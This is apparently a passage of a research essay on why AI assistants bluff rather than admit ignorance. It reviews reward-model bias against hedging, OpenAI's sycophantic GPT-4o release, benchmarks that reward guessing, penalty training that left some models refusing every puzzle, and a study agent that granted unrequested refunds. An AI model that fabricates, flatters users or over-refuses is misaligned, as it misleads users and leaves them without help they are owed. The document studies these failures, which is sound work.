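The shopper with the opened headphones may prefer "You'll most likely get store credit, but sale goods have their own rule" to "I'm not sure," though both replies admit uncertainty equally honestly. Call Centre Helper's advice to avoid the words "I don't know" but offer to find out therefore has some basis in how people react, although a rule that pushed agents to claim false certainty would not.

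These results apply only partly to service work. Nobody expects an adviser to know the outcome of an uncertain event, but shoppers do expect a shop's employees to know its refund rule. Shoppers may be less forgiving of an employee who answers with a probability when a definite answer exists.

Whether people reward confidence also depends on whether they find out who was right. For the first experiment in *Cheap talk and credibility* (2013), Sah, Moore and MacCoun had 184 people, most of them students, estimate strangers' weights from photographs. Each received advice from a fictional adviser whose stated confidence averaged either 95 or 30 percent. After each of the first five photographs, participants learned the person's true weight, and those whose adviser had been confident but wrong rated his credibility low.

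In the second experiment, participants either couldn't get feedback on the adviser's accuracy or had to pay for it. Confident advisers now swayed them whether or not the advice was accurate. The more confident the adviser was, the less interested participants were in paying to see how accurate he had been.

A shopper who rates a chat as soon as it ends is much like the people in the second experiment. If the shop asked her a week later, after she had tried to return the headphones, she would be more like the people in the first. Some people may be suspicious of confidence even without feedback. Palmeira and Heath (2025) found in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* that people inclined to reflective thinking saw moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones.

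### Fabricated answers and refusals

None of these experiments directly compared a wrong answer with no answer. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, in which 599 people each judged 18 replies from an AI system. The researchers had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro write a correct answer and a fabricated one to each question. One group saw only correct and fabricated answers, while the others also saw either a few refusals or many.

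Participants were most satisfied with correct answers, less satisfied with fabricated ones and least satisfied with refusals. They rated the fabricated answers as less accurate than the correct ones, so the fabrications had not completely fooled them.

Some refusals included a reason, either that the system couldn't find enough information or that the information it found was conflicting. Including a reason made participants more satisfied with refusals when these were rare, but not when they were frequent. Participants also did not think the system's other answers were more accurate than those of a system that never refused.

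This is the best evidence here that users' ratings can favour made-up answers over refusals to answer. However, the basic refusal was "I'm unable to answer that question", which didn't offer to find out or suggest anyone else to ask. People might have been more satisfied with "I don't know, but the returns team will". The participants were also judging replies for a study, and might have been less tolerant of a made-up refund rule if it had led to a wasted trip to the shop.

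### When guessing pays

A little algebra shows why the order of these ratings matters. Suppose that a right answer scores R, a wrong answer scores W and abstention scores A. W will be high if raters rarely notice errors. Someone whose answer has a probability p of being right can expect this score from giving it:

pR + (1 − p)W

Answering pays if this is greater than A. As long as R is greater than W, that happens when

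p > (A − W) / (R − W)

The right-hand side is zero if W equals A and negative if W is greater than A, so any guess with some chance of being right scores higher than "I don't know". Nahar and colleagues' participants preferred fabricated answers to refusals, so an assistant rewarded only for their satisfaction would do best by never refusing.

The table applies the formula to the refund question, using made-up satisfaction scores out of five.

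| When the shopper rates the chat, and what an agent who doesn't guess does | Right answer (R) | Wrong answer (W) | Not guessing (A) | Guessing pays if the chance of being right is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the end of the chat; says "I don't know" | 4.5 | 4 | 2.5 | 0% (always pays) |
| After trying to return the headphones; says "I don't know" | 4.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 43% |
| After trying to return the headphones; finds out and calls back | 4.5 | 1 | 4 | 86% |

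If the shopper rates the chat immediately, an agent with a 30 percent chance of guessing the rule correctly earns an average of 4.15 points by guessing and 2.5 by saying "I don't know". If she rates it after trying to return the headphones, guessing earns an average of only 2.05. The agent's knowledge and the shop's policy are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the timing of the survey.

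If the shopper can't tell a right answer from a wrong one at all, W equals R and the formula would require dividing by zero. Answering is then the better strategy whenever an answer scores more than "I don't know", however poor the guess.

Developers can try to set better scores. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a prompt for scoring replies on honesty from 1 to 5. A confident answer that is entirely wrong gets 1, and "I don't know" gets 3. If a confident right answer gets 5, guessing scores higher on average than "I don't know" only when the chance of being right is above 50 percent.

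But that holds only if the scorer catches every error. If the scorer misses a quarter of the wrong answers and gives each of those a 5, the average score for a wrong answer rises to 2, and the threshold falls to 33 percent. If the scorer misses half, a wrong answer averages 3, the same as "I don't know", so guessing scores higher on average whenever the guess has any chance of being right. Carefully worded instructions therefore aren't enough if the people or models applying them can't check the facts.

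The formula also applies to preference ratings once a reward model has turned them into scores. In the standard method, a reply that raters choose over another 60 percent of the time scores about 0.4 higher. So W exceeds A if even a small majority of raters prefer an unnoticed error to "I don't know".

### Raters' dislike of hedging

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, looked for such a preference in four collections of ratings used to train an open reward model. They counted hedges ("I'm not sure, maybe") and expressions of certainty ("I'm 100% certain") in both the replies raters chose and those they rejected.

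| Share of replies containing | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| A hedge | 4.47% | 5.02% |
| An expression of certainty | 2.72% | 2.95% |

Expressions of certainty and uncertainty were both slightly more common in rejected replies, and plain statements did better than either in direct comparisons. Zhou and colleagues conclude that raters were biased against uncertainty, not in favour of certainty. Gaertig and Simmons' participants likewise marked down "not sure" but did not insist on certainty.

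The differences are small, and the raters may have had good reasons for them. When Zhou and colleagues had models answer multiple-choice questions, 32 percent of the hedged answers were right, compared with 53 percent of those that expressed certainty. If hedged replies in the rating collections were also less accurate, even a fair rater would have rejected them more often.

Testing the reward model directly avoids this problem. Zhou and colleagues had it score replies to questions about capital cities. Each reply was only an opening, such as "I think it's", so the accuracy of the answer couldn't affect the score. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, expressions of certainty 0.82 and hedges −1.86. The replies were artificial, but the reward model had learned to score hedges low.

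An assistant can bluff without claiming certainty, because users take a plain statement as confident. In another of Zhou and colleagues' experiments, 25 people saw the opening of an AI's reply to a hard trivia question and decided whether to rely on it or look the answer up. They relied on plain openings about 90 percent of the time, as often as they relied on openings that expressed certainty. When the opening was a hedge, they chose to look the answer up about 90 percent of the time.

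The shift towards confident language also seems to happen during training on human preferences. In the GPT-3 and LLaMA-2 families, base models used more hedges than expressions of certainty, whereas preference-trained models did the opposite. These models are old, but newer reward models also favour confident language.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested how often five reward models scored a right answer above a wrong one on mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning questions. When they added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the right answer, that rate fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points.

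One of the five then led a widely used ranking of reward models. On mathematics questions, it scored an unhedged wrong answer above a hedged right one 73 percent of the time. When both answers were wrong, reward models usually scored the unhedged one higher too, in 19 of 20 combinations of model and test.

The five included the older reward model that Zhou and colleagues had tested. Its accuracy fell least, by 9.4 points, but that doesn't make it a better judge, because its accuracy was so low to begin with that a hedge could reduce it less.

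These tests compare ways of wording an answer, and "I don't know" doesn't give one. They are therefore strong evidence that reward models penalise doubt, but only indirect evidence about how the models would score an admission of ignorance.

### Training on users' approval

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. It began withdrawing that version within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear.

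Users' approval also influenced the decision to release the model. A small number of users tried it first and seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company released it because of the users' response, and later called that the wrong decision. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. This would be like asking the shopper for her rating after she has tried to return the headphones.

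Of the evidence here, this case is the closest to training an assistant on customer satisfaction. It shows that rewarding approval can make a model behave in ways its developer doesn't want, but the fault was excessive agreement, and OpenAI did not report whether the model also fabricated more. The company had changed several things at once and described its explanation as an early assessment. It admitted that it had used tests for hallucination (fabrication by a model) mostly to track progress, not to block releases, and promised to treat hallucination as a possible reason to block a release in future.

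The service agent in Shao and colleagues' experiment also sought customers' approval when it offered refunds nobody had requested. The refunds were real, not an invented policy, so pleasing customers conflicted with serving the company rather than with telling the truth. In one of the researchers' medical cases, an agent whose memory favoured reassurance told a user who had been shot to breathe deeply.

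DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, argues on philosophical grounds that training models on human approval leads them to fabricate. He considers a model that tells a customer a package should arrive in three to five business days, though it has no access to shipping records. He draws on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who distinguished liars, who care about the truth enough to hide it, from bullshitters, who don't care whether what they say is true. DeVilling thinks approval training makes models resemble bullshitters because it rewards them for seeming reliable. The word "liar" in his title is misleading, since he says such a model has no intention to deceive.

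DeVilling did no experiment, and he goes too far when he says that truth plays no part in the rewards. OpenAI lists correctness among the factors it considers when setting reward signals, and some of Google's raters checked whether replies were factual. His argument works better if ratings reward truth along with other qualities that sometimes outweigh it.

His most useful point is about *calibration*, the match between how confident an answer sounds and how often such answers are right. If a model internally assigns a 70 percent probability to each of 50 answers and gets 35 right, its internal estimates match its accuracy. But if it states all 50 plainly, users who take plain statements as confident will be misled by the 15 wrong ones. Ratings that penalise hedges can therefore make an assistant misleading even when its internal estimates are good.

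### Whether service culture is the source

The call-centre explanation combines three claims about ratings, and each needs different evidence. The first is that ratings reward confident answers over honest doubt. Fein and colleagues' tests strongly support this for hedged answers, and Nahar and colleagues' experiment supports it for refusals.

The second claim is that these ratings resemble customer satisfaction scores. ChatGPT's thumbs-up is effectively one, since a customer gives it, often before checking the answer. Paid raters are less like customers, because their employer may tell them to check facts. But some of Google's raters said they lacked the time or knowledge to do so, which would make them more like customers.

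There is little evidence here for the third claim, that the preference comes from service culture. Sah and colleagues' participants were mostly students guessing strangers' weights, and no employer had taught them to value confidence. If ordinary people already trust confident advisers, raters may simply share that tendency. Thistle's coaches deducted marks for "I'm not sure", and reward models give low scores to "I'm not entirely sure", but that similarity doesn't show where the reward models' bias came from.

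The practice of asking customers to rate every interaction may come from the service industry, but AI developers who adopted it would have borrowed a way of measuring satisfaction, not a rule against admitting ignorance. To look for the influence of such a rule, a researcher could have former call-centre agents and other people rate the same pairs of replies, and see whether the former agents rated "I don't know" lower.

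### Correcting the reward model

The bias against hedges can be partly corrected, whatever its origin. Fein and colleagues recorded the reward model's internal activity for answers worded with and without a hedge. They averaged the difference between the two to find a direction in that activity that corresponded to hedging. They then removed the part of the activity along this direction before the model calculated its score.

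| Reward model | Accuracy lost when the right answer is hedged | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (the older model) | 9.4 points | −3.6 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.6 points | −1.5 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.1 points | 1.8 points |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 22.6 points | 0.5 points |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 27.1 points | 0.8 points |

A negative figure means hedging now slightly improved accuracy. The reward models' average score on a general test stayed at 70.1 percent, so the correction did not noticeably worsen their overall performance. They still scored plain answers above hedged ones on questions they could judge correctly, but now scored the hedged answers higher on most of the questions they got wrong.

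A related correction, for answers labelled with low, medium or high confidence, was harder to get right. At full strength, it reduced the correlation between the confidence label Skywork-Llama-8B preferred and whether the model had picked the right answer from 0.35 to 0.13. At half strength there was no such loss. The correction removes some useful information, so a developer has to tune it for each reward model.

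Excessive agreement was harder to reduce. When a user suggested a wrong answer, reward models preferred it 24 to 63 percent of the time, depending on the model, even on questions where they would otherwise have picked the right one. Fein and colleagues could not reduce this without side effects, such as making the model agree less with users who were right. They did not train an assistant with a corrected reward model, so it is unknown how much less such an assistant would bluff.

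Removing the penalty for hedges helps users only if the assistant hedges in the right places. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley asked 210 people to judge whether an AI had picked the right piece in a puzzle. People who saw only the AI's usual message accepted 78 percent of its wrong moves. When the researchers described each piece precisely and added hedges to the moves they knew were wrong, people accepted 36 percent of the wrong moves and still accepted 74 percent of the right ones.

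A real assistant can't identify which of its moves are wrong, and saying "I'm not sure" at random helps the shopper no more than never saying it. When the researchers placed the hedges according to the model's own uncertainty estimates, people deferred to the hedges but didn't make better decisions.

### Making wrong answers cost more than "I don't know"

Another remedy is to change the scores directly, and people do respond to such a change. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) gave participants questions on which an AI's advice was wrong. Access to this advice alone almost eliminated people's willingness to suspend judgement. When the researchers rewarded accuracy and penalised errors, participants relied less on the AI and suspended judgement more often, though still far less often than people without access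 to the AI.

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, allowed 11 leading models of the time to abstain and told them the penalty for a wrong answer, which was up to 100 times the reward for a right one. At the highest penalty, a model should answer only if it is more than 99 percent sure. The models typically abstained on less than 1 percent of questions and got more than 10 percent wrong, so they would have scored better by never answering.

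Mohamadi and colleagues therefore built the penalty into training, a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. The model earns +1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer, where λ (lambda) is a number the developer chooses. Putting these scores into the formula gives the threshold:

p > (0 − (−λ)) / (1 − (−λ)) = λ / (1 + λ)

With λ = 1, answering raises the model's expected score if the model is more than 50 percent likely to be right, and with λ = 9, it must be more than 90 percent likely. With λ = 0, wrong answers carry no penalty, so guessing always raises the expected score.

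They first trained a small model on logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. Without a penalty, it got about 15 percent wrong. With a penalty of λ = 1, fewer than 2 percent of its answers were wrong, and it abstained on about 10 percent of the easier puzzles and 60 percent of the harder ones. The model had learned to abstain mainly where it was likely to make a mistake.

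With λ = 20, however, it abstained on every puzzle, which was more cautious than the scoring justified. A copy trained with λ = 10 was right more than 99 percent of the time when it answered, well above the 95 percent needed to justify answering at λ = 20. This may have happened because a model makes many mistakes early in training. If a high penalty makes it stop answering before it has learned to solve the puzzles, it gets no more rewards for right answers, so nothing in training leads it to start again. The λ = 10 copy nearly stopped answering too. At one point it abstained on 97 percent of the easier puzzles, though this later fell to about 10 percent.

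The downside is clearer in a somewhat larger model trained on competition-style mathematics problems. Some of the figures below are calculated from Mohamadi and colleagues' results.

| Penalty for a wrong answer (λ) | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89% | 11% | Almost none | 89% |
| 1 | 88% | 6% | 6% | 93% |
| 10 | 63% | 3% | 34% | 96% |

With the small penalty, the model gave about five fewer wrong answers per hundred questions and only one fewer right answer. When the penalty was raised from 1 to 10, it gave another three or four fewer wrong answers but about 25 fewer right ones. The more cautious of these two models is the better choice only if a wrong answer does more than about seven times as much harm as a right answer does good. That might be true for a question about a drug dose, but it probably isn't for one about a refund on headphones.

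When a model abstains, the question can also go to another model. Mohamadi and colleagues gave each mathematics question to their most cautious model first and passed it to a less cautious one whenever the answer was "I don't know". The full chain got 90 percent right and averaged only 1.6 attempts per question, but 10 percent of its answers were wrong because the last model always guessed. Leaving out that model reduced wrong answers to 7 percent and right answers to 89 percent, close to what the λ = 1 model achieved alone. Passing a question on helps most when the recipient knows more, but these models differed mainly in how readily they guessed.

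The training needs a reliable way to tell right answers from wrong ones. Mohamadi and colleagues got similar results on medical exam questions, which also have known answers. A shop could use the method for refund questions, because it can check each reply against its own policy. A thumbs-up from the shopper would not replace that check, because she is asking about a rule she doesn't know.

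## Explanations of confident fabrication that need no service norms

A language model could learn to bluff without any contact with service work. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model of the time, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. Because the answers kept changing, they suggest the model was bluffing rather than sincerely mistaken.

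### Why rare facts produce errors

A model can learn spelling patterns from other words, but birthdays follow no pattern, so it can only get one right by having stored it or by luck.

Kalai and colleagues prove that pretraining leads to errors even if every sentence in the training text is true. They compare writing true statements with the easier task of recognising them. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true ones like those in the training text and half are false ones picked at random. Any language model can be put through this test by counting a statement as "true" if the model gives it a probability above a certain cut-off. Roughly,

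share of errors in what the model writes ≥ 2 × share of mistakes on the test

The cut-off is one divided by the number of possible false statements. If there are 1,000 of these, each makes up 1/2,000 of the test, and the model misjudges one only by giving it a probability above 1/1,000. Each misjudged false statement therefore adds at least twice as much to the model's writing errors as to its test mistakes. True statements that fall below the cut-off have a similar effect, because false statements there usually far outnumber true ones and take most of the probability.

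The exact result subtracts two terms. The first is small when false statements greatly outnumber true ones, as with birthdays, where each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The second measures how far the model's probabilities differ from the frequencies in its training text, and pretraining tends to keep this difference small.

Kalai and colleagues use an idea of Alan Turing's to estimate how many facts a model will lack. If many facts appear exactly once in a sample of text, many others probably don't appear at all. So if 20 percent of birthday facts appear only once in the training text, a base model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. Models rarely get capital cities wrong, because those appear often. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) reports controlled simulations in which, as predicted, fabrication rose roughly in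 a straight line with the share of facts that appeared only once. Giving extra weight to 6 percent of the training examples halved fabrication in some cases, but made the model's probabilities less accurate.

The theory does not fully explain why models have often invented references to books and articles, which usually appear in many places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may be a poor way to store titles. An earlier version of the theory also defined facts oddly. *Innovation* (2026) points out that it counted any statement outside the range of the training documents as a hallucination, so a model trained on Wikipedia would "hallucinate" by stating something true that Wikipedia omits. The later version separates true statements from false ones.

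On this account, fabrication should depend on how rare a fact is, whatever the subject. A model would be as likely to invent a minor poet's birthday as a small shop's refund rule. The call-centre explanation predicts more fabrication when the conversation resembles customer service.

The statistics explain why base models make errors, but not why finished assistants keep making them. Kalai and colleagues describe a simple program that would never fabricate, because it looks up answers in a database, does sums on a calculator and returns "I don't know" for everything else. Later training could in principle make an assistant similarly careful, so something must be working against that.

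### Tests that give no credit for "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues blame the benchmarks that developers use to compare models. Of ten popular ones they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". Those nine included tests of multiple-choice science questions, competition mathematics and software repairs. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies from 1 to 10, and its instructions suggest that "I don't know" may score lower than a fair reply containing a fabrication.

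In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested how this could discourage a developer from fixing the problem. They gave 4,326 factual questions to four leading models of late 2025, then added a simple check in which the model answered twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. The figures for wrong answers below are calculated from their published scores.

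| Model | Right | Wrong | Right with the check | Wrong with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check cut wrong answers by about two-thirds in three models and by a third in the fourth. But every model would score lower with the check on a leaderboard that counts only right answers. Without the check, Claude Opus 4.5 left about a third of the questions unanswered and Gemini 3 Pro only about 1 percent. A habit that all assistants had inherited from service talk would not by itself explain a difference that large.

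Right-or-wrong tests make W equal to A in the threshold formula, so they reward guessing, just as satisfaction scores can when a shopper can't yet check the answer. An assistant's fabrications alone therefore can't show whether tests or satisfaction scores encouraged them.

Training on right-or-wrong tasks alone would be more informative. In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3 models only on mathematics problems that had answers. The models still often answered unanswerable questions confidently, which the researchers attribute to the reward for correct answers. But when the models later judged these answers, they gave them low confidence. This stage of training involved no customer ratings, though the models could have acquired the habit earlier.

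If models had learned to weigh the penalty for a mistake, stating that penalty should make them more careful. The four models in the table did abstain more as the stated penalty rose. But when a wrong answer lost three or nine times as many points as a right one gained, all four would have scored better by never answering.

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) found an even weaker response in 12 versions of small open models. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20 to 91 percent. With that line in place, raising the confidence required for an answer from 50 to 90 percent changed the rate by less than one percentage point. These models seem to answer by default, and an instruction can override that default without making their answers depend on the risk of error. Exams could have trained them to answer by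 default, but so could ratings or imitation.

According to *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026), changing how benchmarks are scored would no longer count as a prerequisite if some form of post-training, with no such change, brought errors below 10 percent on a test covering different kinds of unanswerable question. Benchmarks could still have been an original cause, since a remedy can work without removing what caused the problem.

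### What people leave unwritten

People who don't know the answer to a question rarely publish a reply saying so. A thousand people might read a forum post asking whether a shop refunds opened headphones, but only three reply, and those who have no idea move on. A model trained on that page learns from a question followed by answers. Encyclopaedia writers also tend to leave out what they couldn't establish, so "I don't know" could be rare in all kinds of text without anyone forbidding it.

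A researcher could test this by counting admissions of ignorance per question asked on different kinds of web page. Service conversations might well contain more of them than forums do, because an agent on the phone can't skip a question. When GAO tested insurers' Medicare drug-plan lines, staff said they didn't know or couldn't answer in 15 percent of calls. If the rate on forums is lower, adding service transcripts to the training data would give a model more examples of "I don't know", contrary to the call-centre explanation.

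More examples of admitting ignorance would not solve the problem by themselves. The theory in the 2026 paper by Kalai and colleagues predicts errors even when the training text contains plenty of honest abstentions. Suppose a collection has 1,000 true statements of birthdays, 200 of them about people whose birthdays appear only once. The theory predicts errors in at least about 20 percent of replies. Adding 1,000 sentences such as "I don't know Zdan's birthday" would reduce the one-off facts to 10 percent of the collection and the minimum error rate to about 10 percent. But the model would also abstain about half the time, so roughly a fifth of its actual answers would still be wrong.

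The added sentences show that people sometimes don't know birthdays, but not which birthdays the model hasn't learned. Kang and colleagues found the same problem in imitation training.

### Bluffing in everyday life

People also bluff when no employer has told them to. Some exam boards have tried to discourage students from guessing by deducting marks for wrong answers, as the American SAT once did.

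In experiments published in 2018, the psychologist John Petrocelli found that people were more likely to talk with little regard for evidence when they felt obliged to give an opinion and when they expected to get away with it. Both conditions fit a call centre, where an agent has to respond and the caller usually can't check the answer, but they fit a job interview or a dinner party equally well.

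In 1976, Collett and O'Shea published a study in which foreigners asked passers-by for directions, sometimes to a place that did not exist. People in Iran were more willing than people in England to direct them to the imaginary place. The difference suggests that social norms affect bluffing, but the norm here was more likely courtesy to strangers than a workplace rule.

If bluffing is widespread in writing, a model could learn it from many kinds of text besides service talk. A model trained on interviews, forums and opinion columns should then bluff about as much as one trained on the same amount of service talk. The call-centre explanation adds something only if service talk contains more bluffing than other text or has more influence on how an assistant behaves.

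### Signals inside the model

Research on models' internal activity can help distinguish a bluff from a sincere error. Naru News' *If AI doesn't know, why won't it just say “I don't know”?* (2026) describes a finding by Anthropic, which makes Claude. In the model it studied, a circuit that produces "I don't know" was on by default, and a signal that a name was familiar turned it off. Fabrication could occur when a name triggered this signal but the model lacked the fact in question.

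This is hard to reconcile with a learned reluctance to admit ignorance, because admitting ignorance was the default. The failure also looks less like bluffing than like mistaking familiarity for knowledge, as when a shop worker recognises a product and wrongly assumes she remembers its refund rule.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, found something closer to a bluff. They tested ten models from five families on questions with no definite answer and on reading tasks in which the text lacked the answer. Just before a model produced its first word, they compared its scores for the most likely first word of an answer and the most likely first word of an abstention. The higher score matched whether the model then answered or abstained in 97.6 percent of cases.

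They then searched for the parts of each model that determined whether it answered or abstained. In a typical model, this circuit contained about 5 percent of the components. The components that promoted an answer tended to act in earlier layers, while those that promoted abstention acted later and were often too weak to reverse the decision.

Strengthening either group had the expected effect, but each improvement came at a cost.

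| Average across the ten models | Unanswerable questions answered | Answerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 30% | 32% |
| Answer components strengthened | 42% | 21% |
| Abstention components strengthened | 20% | 42% |

When the researchers multiplied the answer components' output by ten, the models hardly ever declined an answerable question. When they multiplied the abstention components' output by 1,000, the models still answered many unanswerable questions, so in that sense the answer components had the stronger effect.

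But the unchanged models declined answerable questions about as often as they answered unanswerable ones. A strong norm against saying "I don't know" should have made them answer unanswerable questions far more often than they declined answerable ones. The models mainly had trouble telling the two kinds of question apart, even though their internal activity held useful information about the difference. A small program that read the circuit's activity chose correctly 12 percentage points more often than the models did. All ten models had already been through instruction training, so the experiment can't show where the circuit came from.

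Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for an origin of confident fabrication in a model's neurons, its smallest processing units. They searched for neurons whose activity distinguished trivia questions that the model had answered correctly in all ten attempts from those it had answered wrongly in all ten, without ever declining. Fewer than one in a thousand neurons were enough to predict wrong answers to new trivia questions with 70 to 84 percent accuracy, depending on the model. Using the same number of randomly chosen neurons gave 56 to 68 percent accuracy.

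Increasing these neurons' activity generally made models more compliant. They accepted false premises, such as that cats have feathers, gave up correct answers when a user doubted them, and followed more harmful instructions. Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons drive a general tendency to satisfy requests, even when that makes the answers less truthful, which is much like how an anxious service agent behaves.

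However, the same neurons also predicted errors in the base models, before any imitation training or preference ratings, and later training changed them less than it changed most neurons. This weakens the claim that example replies or ratings created the tendency, but the base models could still have learned it from service text in their pretraining data. The result also doesn't show that the neurons already made base models compliant, because Gao and colleagues tested only whether they predicted errors at that stage. For Llama-3.1-8B, the selected neurons did worse than chance at predicting errors on questions about things that don't exist.

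### Tests that could separate the explanations

Three kinds of experiment could show how much service norms contribute.

| Experiment | If service norms matter | If the other explanations are enough |
|---|---|---|
| Remove service text and retrain the model from scratch | It fabricates less, even on unrelated subjects | It fabricates about as much on unrelated subjects |
| Train copies on service and non-service replies with equal accuracy and hedging | The service copy fabricates more | Both fabricate about equally |
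| Compare the base, imitation-trained and preference-trained versions of one model | Fabrication rises when service-like replies or ratings enter | It is present in the base model, or rises with right-or-wrong rewards |

Removing service text would also remove true facts about products and policies, so the retrained model might fabricate more about refunds because its training data contained less information about them. Testing both models on unrelated subjects would avoid much of that problem. The developer would also need to replace the removed text with an equal amount of other writing, so that both models had the same amount of training.

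Matching the replies is more practical, because it needs only a small training run. If an agent replies "store credit within fourteen days", the matching reply could come from a friend who had read the same policy. Both would make the same true statement without hedging. The researcher would also have to show the model the policy in both versions or in neither.

OpenAI's GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning. Moon compared imitation-trained and preference-trained versions of four open models. On multiple-choice questions, the gap between confidence and accuracy was on average 9.3 percentage points larger in the preference-trained versions, while accuracy was nearly the same.

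Moon's comparison fits the idea that preference ratings teach overconfidence, but the change was fairly superficial. Rescaling each model's probabilities with a single number removed almost all of the difference in calibration. When the models could abstain and wrong answers carried a penalty, the preference-trained versions scored better than the imitation-trained ones. A model can therefore become too confident about options A to D without becoming worse at deciding when to answer. The comparison was also observational, and the four models drew on only two main sources of preference data.

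*AbstentionBench* measured abstention at successive training stages of Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released a version after each stage. Imitation training and preference training both tended to improve abstention on most kinds of unanswerable question, but on questions that left out necessary details, it fell sharply during imitation training. The last stage, which rewarded answers that a program could verify, made abstention worse.

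If preference ratings had taught Tülu 3 to avoid saying "I don't know", it should have abstained less often after preference training. Instead, abstention fell when rewards depended on correct answers, as the exam explanation predicts. This is the most direct evidence here for preferring that explanation, but it comes mainly from one family of models, and Tülu 3's preference data may have resembled customer satisfaction scores less than other developers' data did.

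Other results show that the effect of a training stage depends on what it contains. In *When Silence Is Golden* (2026), researchers trained models on questions about when events happened. Imitation training made overly cautious models overconfident, even when the examples included abstentions. Reinforcement learning then made a model more honest on the easier set, but on the harder set the model avoided abstaining and answered more of the unanswerable questions.

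## Human services designed to pass on questions they cannot answer

Admitting ignorance helps a caller only if somebody then finds the answer. Agents on Medicare's phone lines for doctors and other care providers were allowed to consult a specialist and call back, but when GAO tested those lines, 54 percent of the answers were wrong. Permission to pass a question on was evidently not enough. Some services go further and have staff whose job is to take the questions that agents cannot answer.

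### Specialists for Medicare's hardest questions

Most calls to these lines were simple. Agents answered about 10 million in the 2003 budget year, and officials estimated that only about 500,000 concerned Medicare's policies, such as when it pays in full for a second operation on the same day. Most of the rest were about the progress of a claim or whether Medicare covered a particular patient. The phone system gave each call to whichever agent was free, regardless of the question or the agent's expertise.

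In 2004 GAO recommended that Medicare screen the calls and send complex policy questions to staff who could answer them. Many other call centres already used *skill-based routing*, in which the system identifies what a call is about and connects it to the agent best qualified to take it. An agent who handles one subject all day gets to know it well and has fewer occasions to bluff, because questions on other subjects go to someone else. But the system has to recognise a hard question before anyone has looked into it. When a doctor's office asks why Medicare rejected a claim, the cause may be an empty box on the form or an obscure rule.

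Medicare chose a design that relied more on the agents' judgement. According to GAO, from January 2005 every centre needed at least two levels of agents and a separate group of research specialists. Agents had to refer any question that required in-depth research. The specialists had extra time and usually replied in writing.

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) runs Medicare, and outside contractors operate its phone lines. CMS's current rules, in *Updates to Pub. 100-09, Chapter 6 Beneficiary and Provider Communications Manual* (2026), keep this structure.

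| Who has the question | What she can do if she lacks the answer | What the caller gets |
|---|---|---|
| First-level agent | Ask a second-level agent for advice, or refer the question | An answer from the same agent, or a transfer |
| Second-level agent | Research it and call back, or refer it to a specialist | A callback within ten business days, or a specialist's reply |
| Research specialist | Consult medical directors, claims staff and CMS's regional offices | A reply within 45 business days, or a letter explaining the delay |

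The specialists also help write training for the other agents and suggest topics for public guidance. Agents can therefore learn to answer questions that they repeatedly pass on.

The main drawback for the caller is the wait. A doctor's office may be able to wait forty-five business days, or nine weeks, for a ruling on how to bill. The shopper with the opened headphones could not, because her right to store credit runs out after fourteen days. Specialists also need time to answer each question. If agents had referred all 500,000 policy questions in 2003, the specialists at each of the 34 centres would have received about 60 every working day.

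It is unknown whether the specialists made answers more accurate. GAO marked its recommendation as implemented because the new process was in place, not because accuracy had improved. The agency reported raising its accuracy standard from 90 to 93 percent, but it sent GAO no new information in 2006 or 2007. Nobody appears to have repeated the test calls.

### When a referral counts as a right answer

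A 93 percent target is hard to interpret without knowing what reviewers count as accurate. At the time of the test calls, an agent met Medicare's standard by giving "an accurate response or referral". GAO objected that agents could do this without giving callers the information they needed to bill correctly. GAO had asked for a stricter standard in 2002, but Medicare had not changed the definition by 2004.

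If this standard scores a referral as highly as a right answer, then A equals R in the threshold formula for guessing, and the threshold is 100 percent. An agent who cared only about her score would then refer every question unless she was certain of the answer. She would have no reason to bluff, but also no reason to care whether anyone ever answered the caller, because a referral to the right department would earn full marks even if nobody there picked up the phone.

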